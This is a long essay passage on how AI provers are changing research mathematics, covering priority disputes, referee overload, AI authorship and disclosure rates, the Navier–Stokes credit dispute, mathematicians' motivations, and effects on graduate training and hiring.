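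Results that people used to release slowly now come out very quickly, sometimes in tweets, which establish priority well but explain theorems poorly. In July, Alpöge announced that Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Hammersley writes in *Frontier models, transparency and trust* that Alpöge did so in a tweet during the football World Cup final, without a preprint. The tweet had more than 39 million views by 27 July.

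One respondent suggests that people should ask around more often before starting work on a problem, as some already do to avoid competing. That works among colleagues who know one another, but less well when the competitor is a company or a stranger with an AI subscription.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) recounts how a few students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) planned a "Mathathon", in which 100 teams would use AI on open problems for 40 hours. Anthropic agreed to give them a million dollars in computing credits, and OpenAI pledged the same. Several thousand people signed an open letter against the event by the Caltech graduate student Tasmin Chu. They expected a flood of poor mathematics and worried that "AI companies will take credit for the effort of talented undergrads".

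Terence Tao and Sergei Gukov, a Caltech professor, got the organizers and their critics talking, and both companies dropped out. The two sides then agreed that the teams would look for new proofs of old results, and that some would spend two months afterwards improving and writing up their work with mentors. One of the old proofs they considered fills more than 250 pages. Researchers can't be scooped on whether an old theorem is true, and a shorter proof is valuable mostly because people can understand it.

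### The load on referees

Refereeing was slow and mostly unpaid before AI, and AI has made papers far easier to write but not much easier to judge. *As A.I. Makes Strides in Mathematics, Mathematicians Urge Caution* (Currier, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* article reporting that, by June, journal editors were complaining of a flood of plausible papers with errors that mathematicians found hard to spot. In October, *AI is shaking up the field of mathematics. But what comes next?* (Brumfiel, 2026) described the result as a lot of extra homework for mathematicians. Leslie Ann Goldberg, who heads computer science at the University of Oxford, told Leiden University (2026) that such errors are likely to spread as people build new results on them.

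Platforms can now produce solutions faster than referees can read them. On the day of KQED's programme, IBTimes UK's *Teenager Builds AI Maths Platform Between Classes* (2026) described Left to Solve, a website built by an 18-year-old engineering student in France. Its users send AI coding agents to work on mathematical problems, and within days of launch the site reported 2,616 solutions. If a specialist needed five hours to judge each one, judging them all would take about 13,000 hours, or roughly seven years of full-time work. Formal proofs would shorten the job, but someone would still have to decide whether each result is new and of interest to anyone.

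Some of the people asked to check AI-generated proofs are in no position to refuse. More than one professor had given one survey respondent such a proof to check. The respondent knew the professors didn't mean to insult them, but found it insulting because it turned them from a collaborator into a "machine checker". Another respondent thinks AI companies should pay for this work. This respondent wants mathematicians to refuse the companies' proofs until they are properly written and cite the techniques they use, even if the companies have to hire a team of editors.

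AI could also take over part of the refereeing, which some survey respondents would like. One of the authors who corresponded with De Bie hoped that an AI editor would reject papers more kindly than human editors do. Hans-Christoph Grunau, a professor in Magdeburg, takes a more traditional view. In a comment on the Leiden Declaration's *Signatories* page, he calls peer-reviewed journals the only way to almost ensure that results are correct. His claim is out of date for papers with a Lean proof, but most papers still don't have one.

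### What an author is

Credit for a theorem normally covers having the idea, doing the work and answering for any errors. A supervisor may have the idea and a student do most of the work, but both put their names on the paper, and either can reply when a reader finds a gap in it. With AI, these roles can be split between a person and a model. In Ryu's proof of Nesterov's problem, the model produced partial arguments, while Ryu picked out the good ones and can answer for the result. Even the people involved may not know where an idea came from. One survey respondent finds it hard to say whether some of their ideas came from AI or occurred to them while they were discussing the problem with it.

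The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June 2026 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, includes among its values that specific authors both take credit for a result and assume responsibility for its correctness. According to The Next Web, it asks individual mathematicians to disclose all use of AI tools in their papers, remain personally responsible for their results, and refuse to grant authorship to AI systems. The declaration's website has listed 4,440 signatories. Strogatz, one of KQED's three guests, publicly supported it. In a comment reproduced by Silicon Reckoner, a newsletter about mathematics and AI, he says that AI could become a powerful partner in discovery, and that the declaration asks mathematicians to protect proof, attribution and the quest for insight.

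The usual argument against AI authors is about responsibility. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) argues that an AI agent can't be an author because nobody can hold it morally responsible for what it contributes, so the people who use it must supervise it, disclose accurately what it did, and answer questions from other scientists and the public. Most publishers already follow a similar rule from the Committee on Publication Ethics, according to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026).

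OpenAI's May paper about the unit distance problem lists "OpenAI" as its only author. When a post on the Computational Complexity blog named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the result was an achievement of the whole company and that it was wrong to single out the people at the end of the process. His point is reasonable, since many people built the model, but naming only the company means that readers who get stuck on the paper don't know whom to ask.

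Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes a longer defence that OpenAI published with its ten results in August. Its staff had prepared the manuscripts and put the proofs into Lean, and they took responsibility for correctness, but its AI system had generated the mathematical arguments. The company argued that claiming human authorship for such a proof would misrepresent both the system's contribution and human intellectual work. One of the Leiden Declaration's authors privately called this clever and "extremely political", because the company was taking all the responsibility and none of the credit.

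Anthropic lists Claude as an author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). Physicists had tried a compromise in February. *What does generative AI mean for science?*, by Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, describes a paper by four theorists and Kevin Weil, a product manager at OpenAI, who was listed "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2. Listing him satisfied the rule that authors must be human, but readers could learn little from it about who had done what.

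OpenAI is right that nobody should claim a proof they didn't devise. But a paper can describe exactly what a machine did without naming it as an author, just as experimental papers describe their instruments. The harder case is a proof in which no human had any of the ideas. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large computer science publisher, requires each author to be an identifiable person who made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for the paper, and it doesn't allow collective authorship. Silicon Reckoner concludes that OpenAI would have to name people to publish its August results in an ACM journal. But if those people only prepared the manuscript, the paper might have no eligible author.

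Two readers of Silicon Reckoner suggested ways to deal with this. One would give credit for a paper's merits to whoever takes the blame for its faults, so a company that wanted praise for its software's theorems would also have to accept liability for the software's mistakes. The other would allow an AI co-author as long as a human author took responsibility for everything. The ACM already makes one exception for authors who can't answer questions, listing those who die before publication if their families agree. But they had to qualify as authors while alive, which a model never could.

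Responsibility seems the best basis for authorship, because readers need someone who can explain a paper and correct it. A company meets that standard better than a model does. OpenAI, for instance, has retracted papers, which Claude can't do by itself. But a human name doesn't guarantee much either, as the respondent with the stalled project found out.

Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, raises a problem that no rule about authors will solve. Mathematicians usually cite the results they use directly, but not every earlier result those depend on. Suppose a person proves theorem A, a machine uses A to prove B, and another machine uses B to prove C. The paper on C will cite B but probably not A. As machine proofs multiply, more human work will be two or three steps removed from new results and go uncited. Machines may also fail to cite work they use directly. Silicon Reckoner complains that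 OpenAI failed to cite a relevant paper in the first of its August results, and the Yang–Mills committee later found a similar fault.

András Juhász, writing in Proofs and Prompts, would worry less about this. He thinks the goal should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether the discoveries come from people, machines or both. Readers of a theorem may well agree, but his view is less comforting for people who need the credit to get their next job.

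### How many papers disclose AI use

Disclosure rules depend on authors being honest, and until recently few mathematicians disclosed using AI. The share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, according to *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026). Only 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed a contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's article on authorship.

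For the September papers in two fields, De Bie has a more detailed count:

| What the paper said about AI | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 55.9% |
| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |
| Used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| Used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |

If all the statements were true, between 35% and 91% of the papers used AI for mathematics. The share would be 35% if none of the authors who said nothing had used it, and 91% if all of them had. De Bie thinks that 35% is probably too low. The range is so wide that it is hard to say how much of the growth since April comes from more people using AI and how much from more people admitting it.

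Mathematicians are more open about using AI than scientists in general have been. In February, Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reported that Peking University researchers had examined more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 disclosed the use of AI writing tools. About 70% of the journals had clear rules on the matter. The researchers suggested that authors feared stigma. One respondent to the mathematics survey looked forward to using AI openly with colleagues instead of "shamefully" alone.

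When disclosure is optional, authors who admit to using AI bear a stigma that silent authors avoid. Requiring everyone to disclose would be fairer, although a claim to have used no AI is hard to check. Kretschmer (2026) argues in *On AI Disclosures* that journals and conferences should urgently require detailed statements, and that academics should treat them as a serious part of research. In his own statement, he reports using GPT-5.6 Sol to find and check facts, to help with the bibliography, and to remind him of words when he could recall only their definitions.

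De Bie recommends that authors name the models they used, say how they used them and for which theorems or sections, and disclose any money or early access they received from an AI company. Some of the authors he contacted refused to name their model. Springer, a major academic publisher, has told the editors of one of its journals that it will require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026.

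### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The argument over Navier–Stokes is partly about facts that outsiders can't see. Kakaes writes in *Transformation* that OpenAI's announcement was controversial from the beginning, and that a long research programme had made the result possible. Some of that programme was public, including Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach to blowup. Buckmaster and Alpöge had also been working on the subject but hadn't yet published.

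Live Science reported in September that Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the two months before the announcement, which raised the question of whether his prompts had reached the company's model. OpenAI says the prompts could not have influenced it.

These accounts could both be right if someone at OpenAI heard that the approach was going well without seeing any of the work or the prompts. Buckmaster would then be right about what started the project, and OpenAI about what it had seen. It's also possible that OpenAI chose the approach from published papers and the timing was a coincidence, or that more information passed between the two sides than the company knows or admits.

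The public evidence is consistent with all of these possibilities. OpenAI's agents needed 88 hours, less than four days, so even a rumour from the week before would have come in time. That makes Buckmaster's account possible but doesn't confirm it. The published work also makes it possible that OpenAI found the method independently, but doesn't show that it did. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Alpöge works for Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. The Lean proof establishes that the theorem is true but contains no record of where the idea came from.

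Even a rumour may deserve credit, because it can save someone with 10,000 agents a lot of computing. Suppose there were ten plausible approaches to a problem, only one of them worked, and each took a full run to test. Trying them in random order would take 5.5 runs on average. Someone who had heard which one was working would need only one run. The agents would still have done all the mathematics, but the hint would have saved more than four-fifths of the computing.

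By long custom, mathematicians in such cases thank the person in the paper, even for a passing remark. Whether OpenAI owed Buckmaster that much depends on what its staff had heard before the run began and what they told the agents to try. Dated messages and the agents' instructions could show this, and OpenAI holds most of those records.

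## Why people do mathematics when machines can

The Navier–Stokes dispute matters most to people who care about getting a result first, and many mathematicians say that isn't why they do mathematics. In *Thinking Hard Above AI*, Bumpus (2026), a professor at the University of São Paulo, reports that some colleagues say they want truth, others say they want understanding, and one occasionally admits to wanting glory. Bumpus wants a voice in a conversation that includes earlier generations. Litt also mentions solving problems, play, poetry, and passing on a love of the subject.

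A machine that proves theorems better than people threatens some of these motives much more than others. Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true will be happy with anyone's proof, including a machine's, but someone who wanted to prove it first will not. Most mathematicians have several motives, so an AI proof can both please and disappoint the same person.

### The panel in Philadelphia

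Strogatz raised the question on 26 July 2026 at the International Congress of Mathematicians. He and the physicist Janna Levin hosted the panel recorded in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026*. Their guests were Akshay Venkatesh, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, and Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society.

Strogatz asked them to suppose that AI could do everything mathematicians do, but much better. It would solve their problems, ask questions they found interesting, and explain mathematics better than Martin Gardner, its best-loved popular writer. He asked, "Will it still be fun for us to do math?" Strogatz thought it obvious that AI would get this far. He had heard mathematicians say that people would still have better taste, but he expected that advantage to be brief.

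Vakil sees little value in debating what happens once machines surpass people at everything, and thinks anyone who predicts an end to human mathematicians needs evidence. In his view, models can improve at anything for which they have enough examples, while mathematicians train students for situations unlike any the students have seen. He offered to bet $20 that no AI would write a Pulitzer Prize-winning novel within three years. Later he imagined being the first person to find a lake on a newly discovered island. A drone might find the lake too, but he thought there would still be joy in a person finding it.

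Venkatesh was also cautious about the premise, but he answered the question. In graduate school he met people who were much better at mathematics than he ever expected to be, and he was still happy to spend his life on a beautiful subject. He later won a Fields Medal, so he may not be the best example of someone content to be less able than others. But most mathematicians have always known that other people are better at mathematics, and have kept doing it anyway.

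He also doubted that proof is the central activity of mathematics. He thinks of his own work as exploring a landscape and finding a story about it that will interest his colleagues, with proofs as part of the grammar. He would like mathematicians to embrace the side of their subject that belongs to the humanities. He said they have emphasized the scientific side since the Second World War because it is easier to fund.

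Kontorovich doesn't think theorems have any intrinsic value. Mathematicians value them, and for now AI companies do too, as marketing. His own goal is to learn new mathematics every day, so he will use AI when it helps with that and otherwise go for a walk or play ball with his kids. He tells his students three stories about a forklift. In the first, you use it to load heavy pallets onto a truck. In the second, you move pallets that didn't need moving, to learn to drive it. In the third, you take it to the gym and use it to lift your weights, which defeats the purpose of going.

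Strogatz then objected to a common defence of school geometry, that it trains people in logic and patience. He said you could play soccer to exercise your legs or because it's the beautiful game, and to him "the content is beautiful" in mathematics too. He wants to do mathematics because it makes him happier while he is alive. This seems to answer his own question with a yes that doesn't depend on being better than a machine. Vakil liked the idea of having both the pleasure and the training, since children who play soccer for fun also get fitter.

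Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on conversations with more than 20 mathematicians at the congress, many of whom were optimistic about what AI would do for their own work in the near future. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, was gloomier. He ended his lecture by saying that some version of today's mathematics would be lost, and that "it's ok to grieve that" (Freiberger and Thomas, *ICM 2026*, 2026). Two months later, about three-quarters of respondents to the MIT survey said AI had made them less motivated.

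### The struggle and the answer

You can enjoy working something out even if the answer is already known. Levin told the panel that she once had to solve Einstein's equations for a black hole. She could have looked up the solution, but she said working it out was still a great moment in her life.

AI can take away this pleasure by changing what the work consists of. One respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues had used AI to settle a few research questions and was excited to see and understand the solutions, but had recently felt deprived of struggling with a problem, which they found "very fun and rewarding". Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral fellow at the Indian Institute of Technology Dharwad, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026) that the few papers Sadhukhan wrote with substantial help from AI brought far less happiness than struggling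 for months or suddenly finding a beautiful idea.

People who do mathematics as a hobby can leave AI alone, much as people who do crosswords don't look up the answers. This is harder for professionals. One respondent doesn't enjoy the "maximum AI" version of mathematics, expects to be a little harder to hire without it, and may prefer to leave. Another worries that mathematics will be less fun if they come to rely on AI, and would like to promise not to use it much but isn't sure they can. Amateurs may therefore end up enjoying mathematics more than professionals do, because they can choose how they work.

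People who do mathematics because they want answers have the most to gain from machines that can do it. The respondent who "just wanted to know" said that pushing the frontier forward had been exciting but was never the main point. But if a machine answers their questions, these people still have a reason to read mathematics but much less reason to do research.

Venkatesh said he often knows what is true long before he has filled in the details of a paper, and that gaining this intuition is the part he enjoys most. Using a machine only to fill in the details could leave him more time for this, but using it to find out what is true as well would take away much of the pleasure.

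### Beauty

A beautiful argument is no less beautiful because a machine can produce others. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is over 2,000 years old. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of its prime factors are on the list. Students still enjoy this proof, even though they can't be the first to find it.

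One survey respondent used this kind of reasoning against colleagues who want to quit. If mathematics is inherently beautiful, they wrote, leaving because AI can do the research better makes no sense, since it treats the beauty as conditional. They called this an unpopular opinion, perhaps influenced by their own "relative mediocrity" as a mathematician, and didn't expect to get a job devoted purely to understanding mathematics anyway.

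The respondent is right about the beauty of mathematics but too hard on the people leaving the field. Someone who went into research to create mathematics can leave and still love it, just as a composer who gives up because a machine writes better symphonies can still love music.

### Being first

AI most directly undermines the motive of being first to prove a theorem, since only one person or machine can be first. A survey respondent called the idea of AI solving a problem they had worked on for a long time "devastating". Another was excited about everything AI would teach us, but disappointed that they would never have the chance to solve many problems themselves. A third feared that AI had made papers they had already written less valuable, because many of the results might now take only one prompt. Those results may look less impressive now, although they were new when they appeared.

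Sadhukhan explains that stronger mathematicians never had this effect because, although they could have solved many of the problems Sadhukhan struggles with, they didn't have time for all of them. Suppose a field has 500 open problems and its best mathematician could solve any of them in a week. At 50 a year, solving them all would take ten years, which leaves plenty for other people. A model of the same ability could run as 500 copies and finish in a week. Even a much weaker model can do a lot this way. Kontorovich points out that if AI solves 1% of 1,000 problems, that makes ten good papers, a fantastic year for a mathematician.

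A graduate student in the Philadelphia audience worried that AI would solve all the easier problems that help people get started. Strogatz suggested starting new areas, where AI can't have solved the easy problems yet. He recommended talking to a friend in psychology, for example, and looking at applied mathematics, his own field. Vakil shared the student's worry and doubted that more than three or four graduate students would invent new fields. Strogatz's advice seems more practical if it means finding a neglected question in another science, which is easier than founding a new field.

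Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect the profession to move away from an "ownership culture" of priority and publication records, towards judgment, communication and looking after a shared body of knowledge. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, assumes that AI will become able to do research-level mathematics and asks what mathematicians' goals really are. The essay grew out of his lecture at the congress, where, Freiberger and Thomas report, he suggested that all mathematicians share an unspoken goal of having their work enter the canon that the next generation learns. He thought this would be the hardest part of the process for AI tools to optimize.

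Sadhukhan, who never cared much about competition, doesn't think it's enough to tell ambitious colleagues to enjoy learning. Many people who love mathematics also want recognition, and that desire can keep them going through years of difficult work. Without that motivation, some may stop before they reach the parts they would have loved.

### Mathematics as a human practice

Max Weinreich wrote the first draft of an essay calling for "total opposition" to AI in mathematics in the days around the Philadelphia panel. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) starts with an experiment by Ronnie Cheng, who had finished a combinatorics paper but not yet released it. Cheng gave the problem to the AI system Danus, which wrote an equivalent proof without having seen the paper. Cheng's work was redundant if the purpose of mathematicians is to produce theorems, but Weinreich thinks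 practising mathematics is an end in itself. In Weinreich's view, a paper matters because it certifies that a person practised mathematics and came to understand something completely.

As evidence, Weinreich points out that mathematicians get invited to talk about whatever they last proved, however minor, and that a problem's importance often puts people off working on it. Both habits have other explanations, since audiences like to hear something new and working on a famous problem for five years is risky. The comparison with athletes is more persuasive, because nobody thinks running is pointless just because cars are faster.

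Weinreich also thinks people need to write a proof themselves to understand it properly, so reading a machine's proof is a poor substitute. Similarly, a survey respondent found it hard to feel that the insight in an AI-generated proof belonged to them, even after following every detail.

Weinreich uses a chess trick to show what could happen to mathematicians who only pass on what machines produce. A novice plays two grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. The novice is certain to get either one win and one loss or two draws, but has only relayed moves between two experts.

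In *Navigating the AI crisis*, Tarik Aougab (2026) of Haverford College treats mathematics as a human practice by definition, arguing that machines can't do all the mathematics, just as they can't do all the speaking or all the dancing. This doesn't mean mathematicians will keep their jobs, since people would still dance if nobody could make a living from it. Aougab recognizes this and fears a future in which hardly anyone can become an expert. Aougab wants to protect people's time and resources to think about mathematics, and sees the profession only as a means to that. Losing the profession might not be so bad if something like a universal basic income gave people the time instead, though it is unclear whether anyone would fund this.

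### Usefulness and the case against refusing AI

The theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Weinreich in *Math after AI*. He thinks Weinreich's position fits a view of mathematics as an art, but he also thinks many of the greatest mathematicians, including Archimedes, Newton, Gauss and von Neumann, cared deeply about its applications. He argues that anyone who cares about applications can't ignore a discovery just because AI made it. He therefore doesn't think AI-free mathematics is viable as an academic field.

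He also asks whether Weinreich's AI-free papers could cite results that used AI. The question became practical when Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. A number theorist who refused to cite their proof would have to keep calling the hypothesis an assumption despite knowing it is true.

Barak's argument works against the whole field refusing AI, but it is weaker against individual mathematicians who refuse it. Weinreich wants departments to reserve some posts for people who don't use AI, so that human mathematicians can survive at least as a minority. A university could do this and still use machine-made theorems in its engineering department, just as it can employ a composer without expecting the music to be useful.

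Someone choosing a career out of a wish to be useful has more reason to teach, or to work with people who have a problem and don't know which mathematics would help, than to compete with a machine that proves things better. One applied mathematician in the survey felt quite comfortable betting that AI wouldn't replace this kind of cross-disciplinary work.

Society may still have practical reasons to want people doing mathematics out of curiosity. Barak recalls that in 1940 G. H. Hardy thought number theory and relativity had no warlike uses and probably wouldn't for many years. Public-key cryptography now relies on number theory, and GPS relies on relativity. Because such uses can take decades to appear, Barak argues, we couldn't tell soon whether a research community made up only of AIs was doing as well as the human one. Sadhukhan adds that if AI became dangerous, we would need people who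 could reason about it without its help.

### What chess can and can't tell us

Barak also points out that chess is thriving, long after computers became better at it than any person. Olle Häggström, who has worked hard at both chess and mathematics, agrees in *On chess and mathematics* (2026) that organized chess has arguably done well in the nearly 30 years since, but he doubts that mathematics will do the same.

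Chess shows that people can keep enjoying a difficult activity, and working hard to improve, even when a program on their phone would beat them every time. It also gives some hope that people will be able to follow what machines produce. In *Blackboards, chessboards and AIs*, Isabel Dahlgren observes that most moves by Stockfish, a leading chess program, look standard to experts, with an occasional surprise. If mathematics is similar enough, machine proofs should mostly make sense to mathematicians, though the first version of the Riemann proof is a counterexample.

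But every game of chess starts from the same position, so a computer's past wins don't spoil a new game between two people. A theorem stays proved once a machine has proved it, and the closest equivalent to a new game is the Caltech students' plan to look for new proofs of old results.

Chess tournaments can also forbid computers, because a game lasts a few hours and officials can watch the players. Nobody can supervise a mathematician for the months it takes to write a paper. Chess also has spectators who follow particular players and would rather watch them than a stronger program, while few people would pay to watch a mathematician work.

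Chess players can ban machines without depriving anyone, because nobody outside chess needs the result of a game. But people outside mathematics need some theorems, and they will accept them from humans or machines. That need gives the public a reason to support mathematics that it doesn't have for chess, though not necessarily a reason to support human mathematicians.

The chess comparison works much better for mathematical contests. Kontorovich said he could get a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by pushing a button, but students still enter and take a timed, supervised exam. Vakil, a formidable competitor in his youth, told the panel that the contest matters to him because it encourages millions of children to sharpen their minds, and that the six problems were never the important thing.

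### Company

Mathematicians may need one another less because of AI, whereas chess players still need opponents. One survey respondent finds AI at least as helpful for research as their adviser. Another has noticed professors referring students to AI when they wanted a human mentor, and a third expects doing mathematics to get "way lonelier". But a fourth thinks that if AI solves all the concrete problems, mathematics will attract different people and may become more social. Litt particularly wants to keep learning seminars, chance conversations that lead to ideas, and students knocking on a professor's door.

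Barak argues that a community of peers has mattered to scientists since Archimedes, but that what the community values has changed a good deal. Sixteenth-century Italian mathematicians won jobs in equation-solving duels and kept their formulas secret, and for much of history people cared more about calculating than about rigorous proof. Since the community has changed its goals before, it can presumably do so again.

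One respondent compares the future of mathematics to the change from television to YouTube. When there were four channels, everyone watched at least two of them, but now you can talk to 20 people and find hardly any overlap in what they watch. The respondent expects mathematical interests to become just as narrow, with far more results known to even smaller groups. Mathematicians would then have less in common to talk about, which would be hard on people like Bumpus, who came to the field for the conversation.

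## Training, hiring and funding

Most mathematicians start research with an adviser, who finds them a first problem small enough to solve. By then a graduate student has usually spent a year or two on courses and problem sets, and has passed written exams and often an oral one. In *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, Glickenstein (2026) explains that the written exams test fluency with definitions, theorems and standard methods, while the oral exam also shows how well a student can explain and adapt. Neither kind of exam shows whether a student can do research. Students learn to do research by getting stuck for weeks, going back to the adviser and trying again, until they have enough for a first paper.

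A PhD student's first problem doesn't have to be important. One respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues got theirs from an older graduate student, who needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations for a more general version of an earlier paper. AI could easily do those calculations now, but the respondent learned a lot from the project, and the older student kept helping them for the rest of their PhD.

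### What getting stuck teaches

Suppose you have to show that among any six whole numbers from 1 to 10, one divides another. You might try sorting the ten numbers into five boxes, since two of your six must then share a box. The obvious boxes, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, {7, 8} and {9, 10}, don't work because 3 doesn't divide 4. From this failure you can see that you need boxes where each number divides every larger one. Doubling gives you {1, 2, 4, 8}, {3, 6}, {5, 10}, {7} and {9}. There are still five boxes, so two of your numbers share one, and the smaller divides the larger.

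A model will give you the second set of boxes immediately. The proof is just as good, but you will have skipped working out what the boxes had to do, which is the part you could use on another problem.

John Urschel, an assistant professor at MIT, thinks students need to struggle on their own. Without that, he says in *Q&A* (Abazorius, 2026), they can "get the impression of learning without actually learning". He wants his students to become better at solving problems in general, as well as to learn the main ideas of each course.

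Urschel isn't against AI, and had just used it in two preprints to solve problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades. One was about the worst case for Gaussian elimination, the standard method of solving simultaneous equations by subtracting multiples of one from another. But he had already had years of training without AI, so his success doesn't show that a first-year student could start where he is now.

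Glickenstein describes a study in which undergraduates, graduate students and professors read mathematics that was new to them. The professors more often checked whether they understood, kept going through confusing passages and made up their own examples. This is consistent with the idea that years of being stuck build good habits, but doesn't prove it, because people who already read that way may be the ones who become professors.

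### The first rungs

AI can now solve many of the problems that advisers used to give beginners. In a February challenge called First Proof, models had a week to answer ten research-level questions and solved more than half. Quanta Magazine likened this to finishing graduate school. In March, a doctoral student at Berkeley gave a more cautious estimate in *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026), putting the best models at the level of undergraduate summer projects and some first- or second-year graduate work. The student guessed that models might match many PhD theses by 2030. In October, Etingof and Gerovitch wrote that a model could produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no help.

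The Berkeley student's advice was not to worry too much and, if AI solves your problem, to learn from the solution and try harder problems until you reach one AI can't solve. That was sensible in March, but it only works if students can reach such a problem. As models improve, the easiest problem they can't solve gets harder, while a second-year student is no better prepared than before. One survey respondent expected that there might soon be no entry-level problems that humans can solve and AI can't.

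Advisers can reply that students can learn from problems AI can solve, just as piano students can learn from playing pieces that have already been recorded. The respondent who began with tedious calculations asks senior mathematicians to give PhD students projects that would be good for them, even if ChatGPT could do those projects. The Berkeley student did something similar on their own, using ChatGPT Pro for literature searches and routine lemmas but mostly not for the questions they most wanted to answer themselves.

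I find no fault with this as teaching, but it can hurt the student who follows it.

A first paper is also a student's first evidence for a job application. The doctoral student who avoids AI for the sake of their own training sees students who use it publish more and perhaps look more attractive to employers. Another respondent has an adviser who expects heavy use of AI, which makes it harder to learn things slowly. Students can therefore keep training on small problems only if committees give credit for work that a machine could have done.

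Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that the profession value the expertise people gain from independent proofs and partial progress, even when AI has produced overlapping work. It also recommends keeping open some ways of contributing that don't depend on AI. The report follows a meeting of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry at Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA) on 22 and 23 October.

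Glickenstein would keep existing exams, normally without AI when they are timed, and add questions that test judgment. For example, students might have to find the first false step in a flawed proof or repair a theorem with a missing assumption. The argument with the boxes {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on would make a good question of the first kind. For dissertations, Glickenstein would allow AI if the student's committee approves, the student discloses its use, and someone checks the results independently. Glickenstein discloses using a language model to help draft these proposals.

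Departments have other advice to choose from. At an earlier Harvard meeting in September, Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026), 24 mathematicians heard from a panel of graduate students and postdocs, then produced recommendations on doctoral programmes. A group of geometers followed in October with Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026). They consider doctoral students the most affected by AI, professionally and psychologically, and admit that their guidelines may soon be obsolete.

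Mistakes in training will take years to show. *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a paper about the future of mathematics departments, estimates that absorbing a deep piece of mathematics for the first time usually takes three to five years of hard work. A student who started in autumn 2026 and relied too heavily on AI might not discover the problem until about 2030, when it would be time to find a job.

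### What a theorem told a hiring committee

In an essay on Terence Tao's blog in September, Bryna Kra argued that hard theorems had served to identify deep thinkers, and that because of AI they no longer do. Baker argued the same month that committees had used publications and journal prestige as a proxy for ability, and that this proxy is becoming less reliable. It was convenient because few committee members can follow an applicant's work in detail. A hard theorem was difficult to fake, and a referee had usually checked it already.

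An invented example shows how much information a committee could lose. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 100 of them are exceptional. Before AI, 50% of the exceptional applicants and 2% of the others have proved a deep theorem. With AI, those rates rise to 80% and 60%.

| | Exceptional applicants with a deep theorem | Other applicants with one | Chance that an applicant with one is exceptional |
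|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 50/68, or about 74% |
| With AI | 80 of 100 | 540 of 900 | 80/620, or about 13% |

Exceptional applicants used to be 25 times as likely as the others to have proved a deep theorem. More of them now have, but they are only a third more likely than the others to have done so. A committee choosing at random would find an exceptional applicant 10% of the time, and choosing among applicants with a deep theorem would raise that only to about 13%, so the theorem has become almost useless to the committee.

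Nobody knows the real rates, and they will differ between fields. A committee could also ask for harder theorems or more of them. But that would help only if AI couldn't supply those too, and it would encourage people to publish as much as possible. One survey respondent fears that applicants will soon need dozens of papers they don't fully understand.

In an essay from Proofs and Prompts, reprinted by the science blog collection Planet Musings (2026), an anonymous tenure-track mathematician reports solving so many open problems with GPT Pro in a month that they could release ten papers in one semester. They think doing so would be clearly wrong, but the traditional measures reward it. They want to be told what counts for tenure. They are tired of hearing that mathematics is about understanding, which they write is true but doesn't help someone who has to feed a family.

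The loss falls mostly on young people. Anyone who proved a hard theorem before 2026 can still cite it as evidence of ability, because no machine could have done the work. One respondent says many senior researchers don't notice this privilege, and asks how a future committee will know that a young applicant is smart if AI can replicate their papers.

### What committees could look at instead

Calegari would focus on how mathematicians hire, publish and train students, because they have much more control over that than over what trillion-dollar companies do. The October summit at Harvard has the longest list of things to reward: broad knowledge, good questions and conjectures, new research directions, formalization, shared resources, community leadership and exposition. The Harvard CMSA report keeps deep expertise at the centre of hiring but recommends considering more kinds of evidence for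 it.

If the goal is understanding, exposition seems the natural thing to reward. Sanderson wants new and compelling motivated explanations to earn academic credit similar to that for proving an open problem. He thinks that unless the profession rewards the other work it claims to value, outsiders will believe proof-generating machines have made mathematicians obsolete. Rewarding exposition would be a big change because, according to Bessis, the best jobs have gone to the people who proved the hardest theorems, and writing exposition could even count against a mathematician.

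A good explanation shows that its author knows what is difficult and what can be left out, but a hiring committee can't tell whether the candidate or an AI wrote it. The anonymous tenure-track mathematician thinks AI already explains proofs phenomenally well. In August, however, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, who helped prepare a human-written version of OpenAI's unit distance result, said in The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession* (2026) that the top models overexplain the easy parts and rush through the hard ones. Even if she is still right, a hiring system that relies on this weakness might not work for long.

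Harvard CMSA also suggests explanatory videos and statements about communication. A video is harder to delegate than an essay, but an applicant can rehearse it and stop the recording whenever they get lost.

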